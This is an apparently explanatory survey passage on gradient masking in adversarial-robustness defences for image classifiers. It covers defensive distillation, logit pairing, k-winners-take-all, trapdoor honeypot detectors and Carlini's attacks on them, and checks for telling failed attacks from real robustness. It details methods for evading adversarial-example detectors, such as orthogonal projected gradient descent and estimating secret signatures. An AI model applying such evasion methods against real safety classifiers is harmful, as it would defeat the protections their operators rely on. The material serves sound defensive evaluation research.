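| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Distillation moved the boundary a little, and on CIFAR-10 the average distance to an adversarial example nearly doubled, to 0.023. But that is less than 6/255, still well within the standard budget.

Saturation doesn't fully explain why FGSM fails on distilled networks. The attack still fails when the logits are divided by T, and Carlini and Wagner couldn't explain why. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepted that newer attacks evade the defence and proposed a revised version.

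### Masking that a network learns

Masking can arise in training without anyone designing it. Early adversarial training often used single-step examples because they take little compute. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that a network can do well in such training either by becoming robust or by curving its loss near each training image so that a single gradient step leads to a harmless input. The training loss is low either way, because the network's weights determine both the attack and the network's answer.

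They tested an Inception v3 network that Kurakin and others had earlier trained on ImageNet with single-step examples. The attack was a variant of FGSM that steps towards the least likely class, with a budget of 16/256. They also tried using half the budget for a random step and the other half for the gradient step. The table gives the share of images each network misclassified.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Trained on single-step examples |
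|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, computed on another network | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The trained network seems almost immune to a single gradient step, but examples computed on an undefended Inception v4 network fool it more often. A random step followed by a gradient step also works better than two gradient steps, so the gradient at the original image was a worse guide than a random direction. It pointed the wrong way because the loss curved sharply close to the image. Gomes plotted the loss of similarly masked CIFAR-10 networks along the gradient and found that it rose steeply at first and then quickly fell again. Saturation doesn't explain the misleading gradient, because the trained network's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary network's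 (0.17 against 0.10).

Tramèr and colleagues proposed taking some of the training examples from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the network being trained can't influence. This reduced the masking and helped against transferred examples, but white-box attacks that used the random step still succeeded about as often as before.

*Fast is better than free* (2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting. During FGSM training, accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to 0%. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) followed a CIFAR-10 network trained with a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), its accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment also fell, from 0.95 to 0.05. This is the average cosine of the angle between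 the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It is 1 if the loss is linear there and about 0 if the two gradients are unrelated.

One network that Gomes trained on FGSM examples at 16/255 classified 71.0% of unaltered images correctly, 88.5% after an FGSM attack and none after PGD. The FGSM attack made images easier for this network to classify, perhaps because it had learned to identify the label from the pattern that FGSM adds.

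*Fast is better than free* recommended a random start before the FGSM step, and suggested that it helps by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random start only raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, and accuracy under PGD was still 0% at 10/255. They also showed that variety isn't why the random start helps. They trained a network on PGD examples after moving every pixel change to one end of its range, and it was as robust as one trained on normal PGD examples (50.6% against 50.5%).

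They argue that the random start helps because it makes the final change shorter. At the recommended settings, the ℓ2 length of the change is about what plain FGSM gives with a step of 7/255 instead of 8/255, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. When they stopped each run before the collapse, plain FGSM training with steps of 7/255 gave 45.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for the full steps of 8/255. Their explanation seems convincing, since the shorter step reproduces nearly all of the benefit without any randomness. They also proposed adding gradient alignment to the training objective, which prevented the collapse at every budget they tried. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes that even a newer method of adding noise leads to catastrophic overfitting at larger budgets.

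Training methods designed for other purposes can also mask gradients. Differentially private training limits how much a model reveals about any one training example by clipping the weight gradients and adding noise to them. Earlier researchers had reported that it also made some networks more robust. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, trained MNIST networks this way. With strong noise and a high clipping limit, PGD's success rate levelled off below 100% after about ten steps against one architecture, but not against a second. They attribute the plateau to masking. Clipping alone may be enough to mask gradients. Gomes tested a CIFAR-10 network trained with clipped gradients, and its accuracy was 54.0% under FGSM, 11.5% under PGD and 0% under AutoAttack.

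### Logit pairing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) claimed the best white-box accuracy of its time on ImageNet. Its method penalises the model during training for producing different logits for an image and its adversarial version. The paper also proposed two methods that need less computation. Clean logit pairing applies the same penalty to pairs of unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits.

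Adversarial logit pairing was reported to reach 27.9% accuracy against targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the released model in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. Raising the number of PGD steps in the original test code from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model gave the attacker's chosen label for 98.6% of images. PGD needed more steps because the loss landscape around some images was bumpier than an ordinary network's. The defence's creators acknowledged the result but said that their published figures came from other, unreleased models. The attack therefore shows that the released model is not robust, but it does not test the original figure.

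In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained their own models with all three methods. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, they compared a common PGD setting (40 steps of 0.01) with 200 steps of about 0.2, then repeated the longer attack from 10,000 random starts. The table shows the models' accuracy under each attack on 1,000 test images.

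| Training method | 40 small steps, 1 start | 200 large steps, 1 start | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training and adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

The two methods that need little compute had hardly any real robustness. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starts reached a high loss. Adversarial logit pairing did about as well as adversarial training, and on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16/255, it kept 10.7% accuracy, compared with 6.7% for adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether this gain is real or comes from a distorted loss landscape. In the last two rows, the combined method does better than adversarial training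 under the weakest attack but worse under the strongest, which gives some reason to doubt the gain.

### A smooth front end

Masking can occur without a visible cause such as a rounding step, random choices or enormous logits. Boytsov and colleagues found a strong case when they put a small denoising network in front of an already trained classifier. They trained only this front end, on adversarial examples, for at most one epoch and with a very low learning rate (around 10⁻⁶). The front end is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, a direct path from input to output that normally helps gradients flow. They looked for numerical problems that might explain the masking and found none.

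An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 91% clean accuracy and 0% under PGD with 50 steps and five starts. With the front end, it kept its clean accuracy and scored 88% under the same attack. The gradient attacks in AutoAttack lowered accuracy only to 75%. Since the front end barely alters an image, Boytsov and colleagues then ran PGD with gradients that ignored it, and accuracy fell to 0%. This is a simple form of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The recipe worked every time they tried it, on three datasets and several kinds of network. On ImageNet, a vision transformer with the front end scored 79% under PGD and 0% under BPDA.

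Starting from adversarially trained classifiers and choosing among three such models at random made the masking stronger. On a sample of 500 CIFAR-10 images, this ensemble had 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 18.2% on adversarial examples computed without the front end. The best model on the RobustBench ranking at the time scored 71.1%. RobustBench doesn't accept randomised models, but a researcher who ran AutoAttack privately could easily have mistaken the 90.8% for a record.

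### Networks that round their numbers

Quantised networks store and process numbers with few bits, often 8 or 4 instead of 32, to save memory and time. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so quantisation could mask gradients even when nobody intended it as a defence. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, a study of language models that run on local devices, and warn that a quantised model may seem to resist simple gradient attacks when it doesn't. An attacker can compute adversarial inputs on a full-precision copy and use them on the quantised model. The researchers claim that this transfer often works better against a quantised model than against an unquantised one.

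They argue from the mathematics of rounding and from earlier research, which gives good reason to expect masking but doesn't show how strong it is in practice. Masking should also depend on what the network rounds. If it rounds only its stored weights, its output still varies with the input as usual, and backpropagation gives a correct gradient. The gradient disappears only when the network also rounds the values it computes from the input.

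## Defences that add local minima on purpose

Quantisation masks gradients as a side effect, but some defences deliberately reshape the loss landscape so that an attacker who follows the gradient either gets stuck or reaches a point the defender chose. Two of these defences have been publicly documented from design to break. One, k-winners-take-all, cuts the landscape into disconnected pieces. The other adds a large decoy minimum called a trapdoor.

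### k-winners-take-all

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the results through an activation function, a simple nonlinear rule. The most common rule, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced ReLU with a rule (k-WTA for short) that keeps the k largest values in the layer and sets the rest to zero:

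φ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is one of the k largest values in y, and 0 otherwise

The defence keeps a fixed share γ of each layer's values, instead of a fixed number k, because layers differ in size. With γ = 0.1, a layer of 1,000 values keeps 100. The rest of the network and the training method stay the same.

Suppose a layer produces the values 0.9, 0.50, 0.49 and −0.2, and k is 2, so it passes on only the two largest, 0.9 and 0.50. The next layer multiplies the second value by 3 and the third by −2, so the second contributes 1.5 to the sum and the third nothing. If a small change to the image raises the third value from 0.49 to 0.51, the third value replaces the second and contributes −1.02. The sum drops by 2.52, although no value in the layer moved by more than 0.02. With ReLU, both values would have passed through before and after the change, and the sum would have dropped by 0.04.

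ReLU also switches values on and off, but only as they cross zero, when they contribute nothing. k-WTA swaps two nearly equal values that may both be far from zero. A smaller γ raises the level at which swaps happen, which makes the jumps larger.

As long as the winners in every layer stay the same, the whole network is a linear function of the image. When they change, it jumps to a different linear function. The loss landscape therefore consists of many small pieces at different heights, and the gradient at a point gives only the slope of the piece that contains it. If each piece were 0.001 wide, and the loss fell by 0.001 across it and jumped up by 0.003 at its edge, the slope would be −1 wherever it exists, but over longer distances the loss would rise at an average rate of 2. PGD would therefore step in the wrong direction every time.

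Xiao and colleagues proved that the plateaus can be very small. Their theorem covers one layer with random weights, m inputs and l outputs. Multiplying the whole input by a positive constant doesn't change the winners, so they consider sideways changes, at right angles to the input. If

l ≥ C · (m/γβ) · log(m/γβ)

for a large enough constant C, then with high probability every input whose sideways change has a squared length of at least β times that of the original has a different set of winners. A wider layer satisfies the condition for a smaller β, so its plateaus are finer. Trained weights aren't random, but plots of the loss around test images from trained networks were also extremely jagged.

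Xiao and colleagues argue that these jumps don't ruin training, because in a wide layer different training images have almost separate sets of winners. A small change to the weights alters the winners for only a few images, so the jumps largely disappear in the total loss over the training set. Training did slow down when γ was 0.2 or less, so for ordinary training they started with γ at 0.2 and gradually lowered it to 0.1.

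Xiao and colleagues intended k-WTA to make adversarial examples hard to find, not to remove them. They knew that Athalye and colleagues had broken earlier defences of this sort, partly with BPDA, which needs a smooth substitute for the part of the network that blocks the gradient. They knew of no such substitute for k-WTA, and expected the errors of any substitute to build up from layer to layer until the attack failed.

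They tested on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.031 and several attacks, including 40-step PGD. Replacing ReLU with k-WTA raised robust accuracy from 0% to 13.1% with ordinary training and from 43.6% to 50.7% with adversarial training. They also tried transfer attacks, using adversarial examples computed on a separately trained copy of the same network, which left the two k-WTA networks with 71.2% and 67.2% accuracy. The gradient attacks lowered accuracy further, so they saw no sign that k-WTA was more vulnerable to black-box attacks.

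### Averaging over the plateaus

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose to study k-WTA because its success would have contradicted the view that masking gradients is a basic flaw. They found the transfer tests unconvincing because networks with the same design can differ greatly inside when trained from different random weights. Even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less. In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) add that black-box attacks may work where white-box ones fail, because masking the gradient doesn't hinder an attack that never uses it.

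The white-box tests were also flawed, because they used at most 40 steps and no restarts, and two of the attacks minimised the ℓ2 distance although the claim was about ℓ∞. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss rose and fell without a reliable trend, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. They then plotted the margin between the true class and its closest rival along a random direction, over changes of at most 0.1% of the input. The plot showed nearly flat stretches separated by sudden jumps.

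They concluded that an attack should measure the slope over a wider area. At each step, their attack draws 20,000 random points around the current image and averages the gradients there:

g(x) ∝ Σ [∇L(x + δ) + ∇L(x − δ)]

The sum runs over 10,000 random shifts δ, each used in both directions. Every entry of δ comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8/255. Many of the shifted points lie outside the perturbation budget, which is allowed because the attack uses them only to choose a direction. Averaging partly cancels the tilts of individual plateaus and leaves their shared trend. EOT works similarly, except that its randomness comes from the defence.

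Averaging gradients doesn't work on every jagged surface. In the invented example above, every gradient is −1, so the average is also −1. An attacker would have to compare the loss at x + δ with the loss at x − δ, because that difference includes the jumps and so recovers the true rise. Tramèr and colleagues describe estimating the gradient from such differences in their text, but their printed formula averages gradients.

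The attack ran for 100 steps, or about two million gradient computations per image. It brought both k-WTA networks to almost nothing:

| Training | Activation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, Xiao and colleagues | Robust accuracy, Tramèr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | – |
| Ordinary | k-WTA | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% | – |
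| Adversarial | k-WTA | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

(Tramèr and colleagues quote the claim in the last row as 50.0%.)

The last two rows are the most damaging for the defence. Adversarial training gives real robustness with ReLU, but replacing ReLU with k-WTA destroyed that robustness. Xiao and colleagues trained with an eight-step PGD attack, which can't reliably find adversarial examples on a loss landscape full of plateaus. The network therefore learned to resist an attack that was already failing, much as in catastrophic overfitting.

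### Trapdoors

In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) defended a classifier by making its adversarial examples easier to find. They borrowed the honeypot from network security, where defenders set up a decoy computer and watch who breaks into it. As their decoy, they train the classifier to give a particular label to any image containing a chosen pattern, called a trapdoor. They expected this training to add a large local minimum to the loss landscape of an attacker who wants that label. An attack that settles there fools the classifier, but a detector can recognise it.

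The defence works as follows:

1. Choose a pattern Δₜ for each label t. In the main tests this was five squares of 3 × 3 pixels at random positions, filled with random colours and blended into the image at 10% strength.
2. Train the network F on ordinary and patterned images together.
3. For each label, run many patterned images through the network and average their activations, the values that the network computes internally, just before the softmax. This average is the trapdoor's signature, Sₜ.
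4. When the network gives an input the label t, compare the input's activations with Sₜ, and reject the input if they are too similar.

The training objective, which the defender minimises over the weights, is

ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ · Σₜ ℓ(t, F(x + Δₜ))

where ℓ is the loss, y is the true label and the sum covers all the other labels. The first term rewards correct answers on ordinary images. The second rewards the answer t whenever pattern t is present, and λ sets its weight. Attackers who tamper with training data use the same method to plant a "backdoor", a secret pattern that triggers a wrong answer.

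The detector measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between the activations g(x) and the signature:

cos(g(x), Sₜ) = g(x) · Sₜ / (‖g(x)‖ ‖Sₜ‖)

The defence flags and rejects an input if its score exceeds a threshold φₜ. The defender sets the threshold from the scores of clean images. For example, to allow 5% false positives, they choose the score that 5% of clean images exceed.

The detector can catch an adversarial example that doesn't contain the coloured squares. At 10% strength, a square of value 255 changes a pixel value from 120 to 133.5, which is more than the usual budget of 8 allows. The attack can instead make small changes across the picture that produce similar activations to those the squares produce.

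Shan and colleagues tested the defence on MNIST, CIFAR-10, and datasets of traffic signs and of 1,283 people's faces. They ran six existing attacks, including FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack. With a trapdoor for every label, the detector caught at least 94% of adversarial examples in every test at a 5% false positive rate, and at least 88.3% at a 2% rate. On CIFAR-10 it caught every PGD example. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.04 percentage points.

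They also considered attackers who try to get rid of the trapdoors. Adversarial examples computed on the original network, before the defender added any trapdoors, fooled the trapdoored network at most 3% of the time. This result is weaker than it looks, because transfer attacks often fail and these had to produce a specific wrong label. If an attacker trained a substitute by querying the trapdoored network, the substitute picked up the trapdoor too, and the detector caught over 95% of the resulting examples.

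### What the theorems prove

Shan and colleagues call a trapdoor effective if adding it to an image produces the label t with probability at least 1 − μ, for some small μ. Their first theorem concerns an attack that turns the image x into A(x). If

cos(g(A(x)), g(x + Δₜ)) ≥ σ, with σ close to 1,

then the attack also produces the label t with probability at least 1 − μ. The second theorem allows for an attacker whose images differ from those used to train the trapdoor. If the two distributions never disagree about the probability of any event by more than ρ, the guarantee weakens to 1 − μ − ρ. With μ = 0.03 and ρ = 0.05, such an attack works at least 92% of the time.

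Both theorems conclude that an attack will succeed if the attacker's image resembles a trapdoored image inside the network. The defence depends on the converse, that successful attacks will show this resemblance. The paper's abstract presents the analysis as a proof of the converse, but the main text acknowledges that the analysis doesn't show that attackers always follow the trapdoors. The evidence that they do is the 94% detection rate, which covers six attacks that didn't try to avoid the trapdoors.

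Zhang, Chang and Lee (2020) raised the same concern in *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors*. A region of wrong answers close to an image doesn't have to attract a gradient search, because the slopes around the image may lead elsewhere. They illustrated this by constructing a trapdoor that arguably meets the training objective but doesn't attract attacks.

### Carlini's attack

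An attacker who knows about the detector wants an image that fools the classifier and doesn't resemble the trapdoor. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) looked for such images on the baseline version of the defence, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

Carlini measured detection by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen adversarial example higher than a randomly chosen clean image. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The defence's paper had reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against existing attacks, and 0.76 against the strongest attack designed for it, which used a budget 6.3 times as large.

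The first attempt combined both goals in one objective. For an image with true label y, the attack maximised

L(x + δ, y) − λ · cos(g(x + δ), S)

where L is the cross-entropy loss, S is the signature and λ here sets the importance of escaping detection. Carlini tried several values by hand, found 5 too small and 10 too large, and settled on 8. After 100 gradient steps the AUC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Shan and colleagues had tried the same objective without success, and Carlini couldn't explain why the results differed.

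A fixed λ can waste part of the budget. If λ is too small, the attack keeps raising the loss of an image that already fools the classifier while the detector still catches it. If λ is too large, the attack keeps hiding an image that the classifier still labels correctly. The second version therefore has no λ and checks the classifier's label before each step. If the label is wrong, the step lowers the similarity to the signature. Otherwise, it raises the loss.

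The two kinds of step often point in nearly opposite directions, so each undoes the progress of the one before. To avoid this, Carlini removed from the loss step the part that affects detection. Write gₓ for the gradient of the loss and g_d for the gradient of the similarity. The step then follows

gₓ − (gₓ · g_d / ‖g_d‖²) · g_d

which is at right angles to g_d. Suppose gₓ is (2, 1) and g_d is (1, 0) in a picture with two pixel values. A step along gₓ would raise the loss but also the similarity. The formula leaves (0, 1), which still raises the loss and, for a small enough step, leaves the similarity unchanged.

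This attack reduced the AUC to 0.02. At a threshold that rejected 10% of clean images, the detector caught none of the adversarial examples. An AUC so far below 0.5 means the adversarial examples resembled the trapdoor less than clean images did. Reversing the test wouldn't fix the defence, because an attacker could stop lowering the similarity once it reached a level typical of clean images.

Shan and colleagues had assumed that attackers would have the network but not the detector. Carlini showed that such an attacker can still estimate the secret signature by running an ordinary attack on many images, letting it converge on the trapdoor, and averaging the resulting activations. The average is a good estimate because the defence relies on these activations being close to the signature. The work took two and a half hours from first opening the code, and Carlini published a recording of all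 of it.

### The amended defence

Carlini had offered to test the defence after a conference accepted the paper, and Shan and colleagues reported the attacks in their final version. They agreed that the attacks broke the basic design, and they made two changes to it. The detector now compares only a random selection of neurons, which the defender can change at any time, and each label can have several trapdoors.

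Shan and colleagues tested these changes on MNIST against two attacks developed with Carlini, using up to 10,000 optimisation steps. The first attack, in which the attacker knew the trapdoor exactly, succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the basic defence and 40% of the time when the detector used a random 5% of the neurons. Extra trapdoors made little difference to it. In the second, the attacker had to estimate the signatures from earlier attacks, and the two changes together brought the success rate below 40%. Shan and colleagues called these results preliminary and asked for tests with stronger attacks. A 40% success rate on MNIST, the easiest of their four datasets, is still a serious weakness. Carlini did not evaluate the amended version and left its robustness as an open question.

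A year later, a group that included Carlini developed the alternating attack into a general method and used it against four detectors, one of them the trapdoor defence (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021, *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*). For the trapdoor defence, they attacked the CIFAR-10 model that its creators had released. They first confirmed that the trapdoors still caught a naive attack, FGSM, which cut the classifier's accuracy to 6% but produced examples that the detector recognised with an AUC of 0.994.

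Their attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label and escape detection. With a budget of 0.01 and 5% false positives, it succeeded 100% of the time, whereas the original paper had reported 2%. They then made the detector so strict that it rejected half of all clean images. According to their results table, the attack still succeeded 93% of the time, compared with about 50% for a version that alternated between the two goals without the right-angle correction. The correction evidently matters most when the detector is strict. The defence's creators confirmed that the adversarial examples escaped detection.

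Like the amended defence, the model in this test ignored a random sample of neurons. Bryniarski and colleagues don't state how large the sample was, so the result may not apply to the setting that used only 5% of the neurons. It does show that selecting neurons at random isn't enough in itself. The remaining evidence for the amended defence is a preliminary test on MNIST in which a large share of attacks succeeded.

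### Related designs

Zhang and colleagues proposed steering the search more directly by adding attractors, points that all the surrounding gradients lead towards. They create these with a decoder for digital watermarks, which are faint patterns hidden in a picture. The decoder measures how strongly each of several watermarks is present, and the defence adds one of these measurements to each class probability. An attacker who raises the combined score for "dog" also strengthens the watermark tied to "dog", which a detector looks for.

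On CIFAR-10, this cut the success rate of an existing attack, DeepFool, to 1.9%, or 3.3% when the attack took the detector into account. But an attacker with full access could separate the decoder from the classifier and attack the classifier alone. Zhang and colleagues blend the two networks to make this harder, but admit that the blending may be a weak point. They tested the defence against 18 known attacks, none of them designed to undo the blending, so the evidence for it is similar to the evidence for trapdoors before Carlini's attack.

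Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, adapted trapdoors to text classifiers. They wanted to catch attacks that search for a single two-word phrase that changes the label of almost any text. On one set of film reviews, such phrases cut a classifier's accuracy to 1.7% when the attack targeted the negative label and 0.4% when it targeted the positive one. The defender plants other phrases as trapdoors, for example by adding "queen gambit" to negative reviews and training the classifier to label them positive. A second network is trained to detect inputs that set off a trapdoor. Le and colleagues report that it caught up to 99% of attacks, in most cases with under 2% false positives. *Let Them Steal* (2026) uses honeypots to misdirect attackers who try to copy a language model by querying it.

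## Telling whether an attack has failed or the model is robust

k-WTA and trapdoors both looked strong until somebody examined why the attacks on them had failed. An evaluator who measures a high robust accuracy should therefore test the attack before believing the score. Most of the available checks look for a result that couldn't occur if the attack were working properly, such as a stronger attacker doing worse than a weaker one.

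### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest a masked gradient. An evaluator would probably look for them in this order, since the first three need only ordinary FGSM and PGD runs:

1. An attack with no limit on the change leaves some accuracy. At a budget of 255/255, the true robust accuracy of any useful classifier is 0%, because the attacker can replace the whole picture.
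2. A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful. Every change allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so the true robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, and a much larger budget should lower it noticeably.
3. A one-step attack beats an iterative one. PGD has many chances to improve on a single step, so if FGSM does better, PGD has probably got stuck in a local minimum.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. If adversarial examples fill one part in 100,000 of that region, this many samples will hit one about 63% of the time.
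5. A black-box attack beats a white-box one. A white-box attacker can do anything that a black-box attacker can, so if ignoring the gradient works better, the gradient is misleading.

Any of these results means the attack needs repair and its score doesn't show how robust the model is. A model can also have working gradients without being robust. Two of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined did not rely on obfuscated gradients. One was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. The other, a variant called cascade adversarial training, kept 15% at 0.015.

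Gomes proposed that a large drop in accuracy from a single-step attack to the strongest attack available is another sign of masking. Among networks without masking, accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under AutoAttack rose and fell together. For example, one adversarially trained network scored 68.0% under FGSM and 61.5% under AutoAttack. A published defence called Feature Scatter scored 71.5% under FGSM but only 39.0% under AutoAttack.

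### Accuracy against the budget

The first two signs are easiest to see on a plot of robust accuracy against the budget. The curve should start at the clean accuracy, never rise, and reach zero. On CIFAR-10 it should be near zero by a budget of 128/255, because the attacker can then turn every picture into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that picture a single label, which is correct for only a tenth of the test set.

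How quickly accuracy falls as the perturbation limit grows also matters. Feature Scatter's accuracy under PGD was 67.5% at 8/255 and 61.5% at 16/255, and it reached 0% only when Gomes removed the limit. An adversarially trained network in the same comparison fell from 60.5% to 34.5% when the limit doubled. Feature Scatter would have passed a quick check of the other signs, because the unlimited attack always succeeded and SPSA, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs, left accuracy at 67.0%, almost the same as PGD's 67.5%.

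An evaluator should plot the raw accuracy from each run against the perturbation limit. An adversarial example found at 8/255 can also be counted as a success at 16/255, which gives a tighter upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy. But pooling the results this way hides any rise in accuracy at larger limits, which would be a sign that the attack had failed.

### Slices of the loss landscape

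If the curve looks wrong, plotting the loss near a few images can suggest why. In Gomes's plots along the gradient, the loss of masked networks rose steeply and then fell. The loss of an undefended network rose quickly and stayed high, while that of a robust network rose much less.

A two-dimensional slice adds a second direction. The evaluator chooses an image x, a direction u (usually the sign of the gradient) and a random direction v, and computes

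L(x + a·u + b·v)

for a grid of values of a and b. A grid of 101 by 101 takes 10,201 runs of the model and no gradients beyond the one that sets u, so masking can't stop the evaluator from drawing it.

A steady slope in the loss plot suggests that the gradient is a good guide for the attack. A completely flat surface points to rounding or saturation, and one full of small, abrupt jumps points to a defence like k-WTA. If the surface changes when the evaluator plots it again, the defence is randomised. For a very confident classifier, plotting the margin between the logits also helps, because the cross-entropy loss can round to zero while the margin still slopes.

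The scale of a plot can hide narrow plateaus. On such a grid, points spread from −8/255 to 8/255 are 0.16/255 apart, which may be too coarse to show them. Tramèr and colleagues saw the plateaus of k-WTA by plotting changes of at most 0.1%. A slice also covers only two directions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images, so a smooth plot can't rule out adversarial examples elsewhere.

### Indicators from the attack's own run

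Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned this kind of inspection into six measurements that a program can make automatically. Each corresponds to a particular fault, so it also suggests what to try next:

| What the program finds | What to try |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or missing | A smooth substitute for the step that blocks it |
| The loss at the same input varies between runs | Averaging over the randomness |
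| The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a harmless later point | Keeping the best point found |
| The loss was still improving when the attack stopped | More steps, or a different step size |
| The examples fool the substitute model used to compute them, but not the defended one | An attack fitted to the whole defence |
| The attack fails even with no limit on the change | A different objective or starting point |

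The third fault is entirely in the attack's code. During a PGD run, the model may misclassify the image at step 12 but classify it correctly again by step 20, and a program that checks only the final image will count the model as robust.

### Planting an adversarial example

All these checks have the same difficulty: the evaluator doesn't know whether there was an adversarial example to find. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, by Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, gets round this by changing the model so that there certainly is one. The test works as follows:

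1. Take a test image and draw random altered versions of it, most of them well inside the budget and at least one at its edge.
2. Run them through the defended network and record its features, the values that enter the final layer.
3. Replace the final layer with a new one that has two classes. Fit it to give the original image and the inner points one label and the edge points the other.
4. Attack the modified network with the original budget.

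The edge points are adversarial examples for the new classifier, so an attack that finds none has failed. Any rounding, randomness or other obstruction before the final layer is still in place, so the attack has to get past it. The evaluator repeats the test for many images and tries random search to check that the adversarial examples aren't too easy to find.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defences. In 11 cases the attack from the original paper failed it, while stronger attacks that broke those defences passed. Failing is strong evidence against an evaluation, but passing is weaker evidence for it, because the attack has only found planted examples in a modified model, and the real ones may be harder to find.

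### A worked diagnosis: ballot readers

Vote-counting machines in the United States scan paper ballots and decide whether each bubble is marked or blank. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), Mahmood, Verma and colleagues trained image classifiers for this task and found masked gradients in networks that had no defences.

The images were greyscale and measured 40 × 50 pixels. One training set contained only blank and filled bubbles, and a larger one added 423,703 artificial borderline marks. The ResNet-20 network labelled more than 99.9% of plain bubbles correctly after training on either set.

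Under PGD, the network trained on the larger set had 16.6% accuracy at every budget from 4/255 to 255/255. APGD became less effective as the budget grew, with accuracy rising from 16.8% at 4/255 to 64.4% at 255/255. Against the network trained on plain bubbles, neither attack found an adversarial example at any budget, though FGSM succeeded every time at 255/255. These results show the first three warning signs.

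Mahmood and colleagues then looked at the gradients of 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles on the first step of PGD. For the network trained on plain bubbles, every entry of the gradient was exactly zero for all 1,000 images. For the other network this happened with 179 images, close to the share that survived PGD, as one would expect if those images never moved. (The paper doesn't explain how FGSM could succeed where the first gradient was zero.)

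To find the cause, they compared two borderline marks that looked alike, only one of which had a zero gradient. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the two logits is

(p₁ − 1, p₂)

where p₁ is the probability of the true class and p₂ that of the other. The image with a working gradient had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, which make p₂ about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶. That is tiny, but PGD needs only its sign. The other image had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, which make p₂ about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. This is below the range in which 32-bit numbers keep their full precision, and the computer returned zero. Since p₁ had also rounded to exactly 1, both entries vanished, and backpropagation carried the zeros all the way to the pixels.

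The same saturation invalidated the tests of defensive distillation, where the temperature had inflated the logits. Here, the task was presumably so easy that ordinary training pushed the logits far apart. Random starts don't reliably fix this, because the gradient can still be zero after the first step.

The repair was to compute the loss from the logits. The DLR loss needs a third logit, which a two-class model doesn't have, so Mahmood and colleagues kept only its numerator. This leaves the untargeted Carlini–Wagner loss. The table shows accuracy under APGD with each loss:

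| Budget | Larger set, cross-entropy | Larger set, logit loss | Plain bubbles, cross-entropy | Plain bubbles, logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 16.8% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 8/255 | 30.4% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 16/255 | 64.7% | 0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| 32/255 | 64.7% | 0% | 100% | 92.1% |
| 64/255 | 64.5% | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| 255/255 | 64.4% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

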